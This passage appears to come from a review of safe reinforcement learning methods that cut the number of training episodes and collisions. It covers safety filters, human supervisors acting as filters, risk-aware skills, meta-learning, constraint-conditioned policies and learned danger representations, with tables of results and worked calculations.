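If a robot fails once in 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, only one transition in 500,000 contains a failure. A model that never predicts failure is still right about the other 499,999, so learning to predict failures barely reduces its training loss. After 300 real episodes, there is a 74% chance that the data contain no failures. The agent could then generate a million imagined episodes without an accident. LAMBDA's pessimism may not help, because all versions of the model can miss the same failures.

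A learned model can do better when a rare accident is a combination of more common events. Suppose the robot hits a worker only when the floor is wet and a worker steps out, and that these happen independently in 5% and 2% of episodes. The combination occurs on average once in 1,000 episodes, so the robot needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of encountering it. For the same chance of encountering each event separately, it needs only 59 episodes for a wet floor and 149 for a worker stepping out. A model that has learned how the robot brakes on a wet floor and how workers move could predict the collision before it happens, but only if its predictions remain accurate for a combination missing from its training data.

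### Filters that correct the agent's actions

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if necessary. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Safe and Sample-efficient Reinforcement Learning for Clustered Dynamic Environments*, tested one on a simulated vehicle that has to cross an area with 50 moving obstacles. The vehicle earns a reward only on the far side. For each obstacle, the filter calculates

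φ = d_min² − d² − k · v,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, v is the speed at which the two are moving apart, and k is a constant. If φ is zero or more, the filter looks for accelerations that make it fall and picks the one closest to the agent's choice. With d_min = 1 metre, k = 2 and an obstacle 2 metres away, φ is −1 if the obstacle approaches at 1 metre per second and +1 if it approaches at 2. The filter intervenes only in the second case.

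Chen and Liu trained each agent for up to 1,000 episodes, stopping early if its average reward over 20 episodes reached a target. They averaged the results over ten runs. The collision rates come from training runs of 50 episodes.

| Method | Episodes to target | Steps to target | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 (not reached) | 1,000,000 | 31.7% |
| Novelty bonus, no filter | 1,000 (not reached) | 1,000,000 | 47.8% |
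| Filter | 254 | 240,000 | 0.8% |
| Filter and penalty | 331 | 320,000 | 1.0% |
| Filter and demonstrations | 26 | 8,464 | 0.8% |
| Filter and novelty bonus | 23 | 6,183 | 1.4% |

Without a filter, the agent learned to wait at the near side, where no obstacle could reach it. The filter prevented most collisions but gave no guidance on how to cross, and about half of the episodes with the filter still ended without success.

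The demonstrations come from the filter. In the basic version, the agent receives no signal when the filter replaces its action, so it attributes the result to an action that the vehicle never took. In the improved version, the agent stores the filter's actions separately and trains on a fixed mixture of these and its own. The improved version needed about a tenth as many episodes and a twenty-eighth as many steps as the basic version. Steps fell more than episodes because successful episodes are shorter. The average episode lasted about 945 steps with the filter alone, close to the maximum of 1,000, and about 326 when the agent also learned from the filter's actions.

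The novelty bonus rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. With the bonus alone, the agent collided more often and never reached the target, but it needed the fewest episodes of all when the filter was added. Changing how the agent explored therefore saved a lot of data here, but only once it could explore without crashing.

This reduction in episodes depends on the filter having the exact equations of the vehicle's motion and correct sensor readings of every obstacle's position and velocity. Learning those equations from data would take extra episodes. Even with exact equations, some collisions still happened because obstacles surrounded the vehicle and left it no safe action.

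### A person as the filter

Where nobody can write such a formula, a person can watch the robot and intervene, as Saunders and colleagues propose in *Trial without Error* (2018). Each training step then takes some of that person's time. At ten steps per second, watching the 240,000 steps of the filter-only agent would take 6.7 hours, while watching the 8,464 steps of the agent with demonstrations would take 14 minutes. Similarly, As and colleagues argue that sample efficiency is especially valuable in safety-critical tasks because it can reduce the need for supervision.

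Supervision takes many hours of human time when danger is rare. If a robot fails once in 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, the observer has to watch for almost 14 hours, on average, to prevent one accident. An observer who overlooks one dangerous moment in ten fails to prevent one accident in ten. A classifier could learn from the observer's decisions and eventually take over, but collecting 25 dangerous examples would take about 350 hours.

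Sample efficiency also depends on what the agent learns from the filter's interventions. The penalty in the table, based on an idea from Saunders and colleagues, reduces the agent's reward in proportion to the squared difference between its action and the filter's. The agent with this penalty needed more episodes than the agent with the filter alone. Chen and Liu conclude that learning safe control from a penalty is too hard for the agent, whereas a demonstration shows it directly what to do.

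### Skills from recorded demonstrations

Demonstrations can also come from recordings made before training. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2025) use these recordings to learn skills, which are typical sequences of ten actions. A network compresses each sequence into ten numbers, and the agent chooses one skill at a time instead of ten separate actions.

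A second network predicts the risk of using a skill in a given state. Violations are rare in the recordings, and a skill that caused none may still have come very close. Zhang and Guo therefore label a skill as dangerous if a violation followed within ten steps, and leave all other examples unlabelled instead of calling them safe. In their experiments, the network minimises

λ · L₁(dangerous) + max(0, L₀(unlabelled) − λ · L₀(dangerous)),

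where L₁ penalises low risk predictions, L₀ penalises high ones, and λ is the estimated share of dangerous examples. The subtraction allows for dangerous examples hidden among the unlabelled ones, so the network pays less for giving some of those a high risk.

Before each decision, the agent samples 512 skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, and samples new skills similar to those. It does this six times, which takes about 3,000 risk predictions but no steps in the environment.

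Zhang and Guo compared their method with three others on simulated walking and running robots. Each method trained for a million online steps, and each result is an average of three runs. The table shows the average reward per step divided by the total number of violations, multiplied by 1,000.

| Robot | Skills with risk planning | Recovery RL | CPQ | SMBPO (learned model, no demonstrations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
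| Ant | 23.54 | 13.12 | 11.80 | 28.68 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 | 146.30 | 92.25 | 147.00 |
| Hopper | 8.86 | 7.10 | 6.21 | 5.74 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

This ratio can favour a method that has learned very little. A reward of 1 per step with 100 violations gives a score of 10, while a reward of 4 with 500 violations gives 8. On Ant, SMBPO had the best score although its policy earned little reward. The reward curves are better evidence for the new method, which earned more than the others on three robots and about as much as Recovery RL and SMBPO on Cheetah.

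Performance on Ant and Hopper fell substantially when Zhang and Guo removed the risk predictor but kept the skills, so the gain doesn't come from imitation alone.

Zhang and Guo describe the recordings only as a small dataset, so the total amount of data is unknown. They say that such recordings can come from a human expert or a trained safe agent. If they come from an agent, the total should also include that agent's training episodes and violations.

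### Starting from related tasks

Meta-learning uses earlier tasks to learn a new one faster. Ni and Kamgarpour apply it to a robot that can train freely in many simulated environments but must stay within its cost limit in every real episode.

In the simulator, their method collects a set of reference tasks, so that almost any new task will be close to one of them. It finds a good policy for each reference task and one cautious policy that is safe in all tasks. In the real task, it works as follows:

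1. Choose the stored policy with the highest predicted return.
2. Use the cautious policy in most episodes and the chosen one in a small, random share.
3. If the average return or cost differs too much from the prediction, discard the chosen policy and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, gradually increase its share.

The robot doesn't have to learn a policy from scratch, only to find out which of the stored policies suits the new task. With a safety margin of ζ for the cautious policy, this takes about

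C(D) / (ζ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵)

samples from the real task, leaving out logarithmic factors. C(D) measures the variety of the task distribution D. It is the smallest number of reference tasks such that a new task is almost certainly within a given distance of at least one of them. Suppose that warehouses differ only in the grip of their floors, which varies evenly between 0 and 1. About 50 reference tasks are then enough to have one within 0.01 of any new warehouse. If two properties vary in this way, the number is 2,500, and with four it is more than 6 million.

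The best rate that Ni and Kamgarpour cite for safe exploration without earlier tasks has S²A/(1 − γ) in place of C(D), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Earlier tasks therefore help most when there are many states and the tasks are similar.

But the required distance is very small. It scales as ζε(1 − γ)³, which is 0.00005 for γ = 0.9, ζ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. At that distance, even the warehouses that differ only in grip need about 10,000 reference tasks. In a grid with 49 squares and 4 actions, S²A/(1 − γ) is about 96,000, so the bound is about ten times lower with earlier tasks. At ε = 0.01, C(D) rises to 100,000, which removes the advantage. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the training phase offers little benefit when tasks vary evenly in many ways.

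They also prove a matching lower bound. For some task distributions, no algorithm can find a safe, near-optimal policy with fewer samples, apart from logarithmic factors, even if it can sample any state and action of the new task.

The bound applies only to samples from the real task. The training phase begins by drawing ln²(δ)/δ² simulated tasks, and the overall guarantee fails with probability up to 26δ plus another term. For 95% confidence, δ must be below 0.002, which requires drawing more than 10 million simulated tasks before learning starts.

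Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid with forbidden areas, where the robot sometimes moves in a random direction. The tasks differed only in the amount of randomness. The best route passed between the forbidden areas when randomness was low and went around the edge when it was high. Over ten test tasks, the method lost about half as much total return during learning as the best baseline, and every method stayed within the cost limit.

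All methods started from the same cautious policy, so the comparison is a fair test of how they use the new task's data. But the stored policies were calculated from a known model, so the training phase needed almost no samples. The method also has no guarantee if the new task is unlike the simulated ones.

A curriculum orders the earlier tasks, usually from easy to hard. The warehouse robot could practise in an empty hall, then among slow vehicles, and finally near people. Suppose these stages take 3,000, 2,000 and 4,000 episodes, while training near people from the start takes 8,000. The curriculum needs 1,000 more episodes in total but halves the number near people, and the robot makes its worst mistakes in the empty hall.

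### One policy for many cost limits

Sometimes only the cost limit changes between tasks. A delivery robot may need a stricter limit during the day, when people are around, than at night. Training a separate policy for every limit would multiply the number of training episodes needed.

In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) train one policy that takes the cost limit as an input. They assume that the estimated return or cost of an action can be split into features of the state and action, and weights that depend only on the limit. Data collected under a few limits can then be used to estimate return and cost under others. They update the policy with CVPO's method, solving for the Lagrange multiplier on cost once for each limit.

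Yao and colleagues had their agent collect data under limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested it at 13 limits between 10 and 70, some of them outside the training range. In four of five tasks, it exceeded the limits by less on average than the four baselines did. With a simulated drone, it exceeded the limit by an average of 0.2, while a method that blended separately trained policies exceeded it by 48. Training the blended policies at six limits reduced this only to 30. On the fifth task, with a four-legged robot, the blended policies exceeded the limit by less than the agent did (0.2 compared with 3.1) but earned slightly less reward.

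Yao and colleagues claim that their method is at least twice as sample-efficient as the blended policies, but they compare the number of limits used in training, not the number of episodes. If each of the method's three training limits needs as much data as an ordinary policy, the method needs three times as much data as training for a single limit. It saves data only for a user who needs policies for more than three limits. For all 13 limits, it would need 77% fewer episodes than training separate policies.

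### Learning how far away danger is

An agent can also use its own episodes more efficiently by learning to recognise danger. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out that severe penalties early in training can make an agent overestimate the risk everywhere. In a small grid surrounded by water, their agent learned to move back and forth between a few squares and never reliably reached the goal. When they included the distance to the nearest water in its observations, it could tell safe squares from risky ones and learned to reach the goal.

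Usually nobody can provide this distance, so Mani and colleagues train a network to estimate it. At the end of each episode, they label every state with the number of steps until the next violation, up to a fixed maximum. The network learns to predict the probability of each number, and the agent receives these probabilities along with its normal observations. For example, a state might have a 60% chance of a violation in one to five steps and a 40% chance of none within the maximum.

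The table compares CPO, the trust-region method, with and without this network. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, and each result is an average of five runs.

| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with safety features |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, final return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Pen drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving, final success rate | 9% | 47% |
| Total cost of driving collisions during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
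| PointGoal1, final return | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| PointGoal1, cost per 100 training steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |

The features improved returns considerably and reduced harm during training by 28%, 26% and 7%. They require only some extra computation because the network learns from episodes the agent runs anyway. The features also improved returns and reduced harm for three other algorithms, although the gains were sometimes small. Since all agents trained for a fixed number of steps, the table doesn't show how many steps the features would save.

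A further test separated the effect of the information from the effect of how the network learned it. When the network predicted only the expected probability of a violation under the current policy, CPO did not improve, probably because its cost estimates already contained this information. Predicting the number of steps helped, and helped more when the network also learned from older policies' episodes.

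The features can also transfer to another task. Mani and colleagues trained them on PointButton1 and reused them on PointGoal1, where the agent learned faster and met its cost limit sooner than ordinary CPO. But if the features stayed fixed, the agent's final performance was worse than with features trained on PointGoal1 from the start, because the hazards in the two tasks are distributed differently. Continuing to train the features on PointGoal1 closed this gap. The steps spent on PointButton1 should count toward the total number of training steps unless the agent had to learn that task anyway.

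Mani and colleagues note that the features underestimate danger that lies far ahead. A robot that enters a long, one-way aisle with a hole at the end gets a low risk estimate, although it can no longer avoid the hole. Rare failures are also harder to learn from. The agents in these experiments dropped the pen thousands of times, but if a robot fails once in 1,000 episodes, almost every label will be "no violation", and the network will have little to learn from until more failures or near misses occur.
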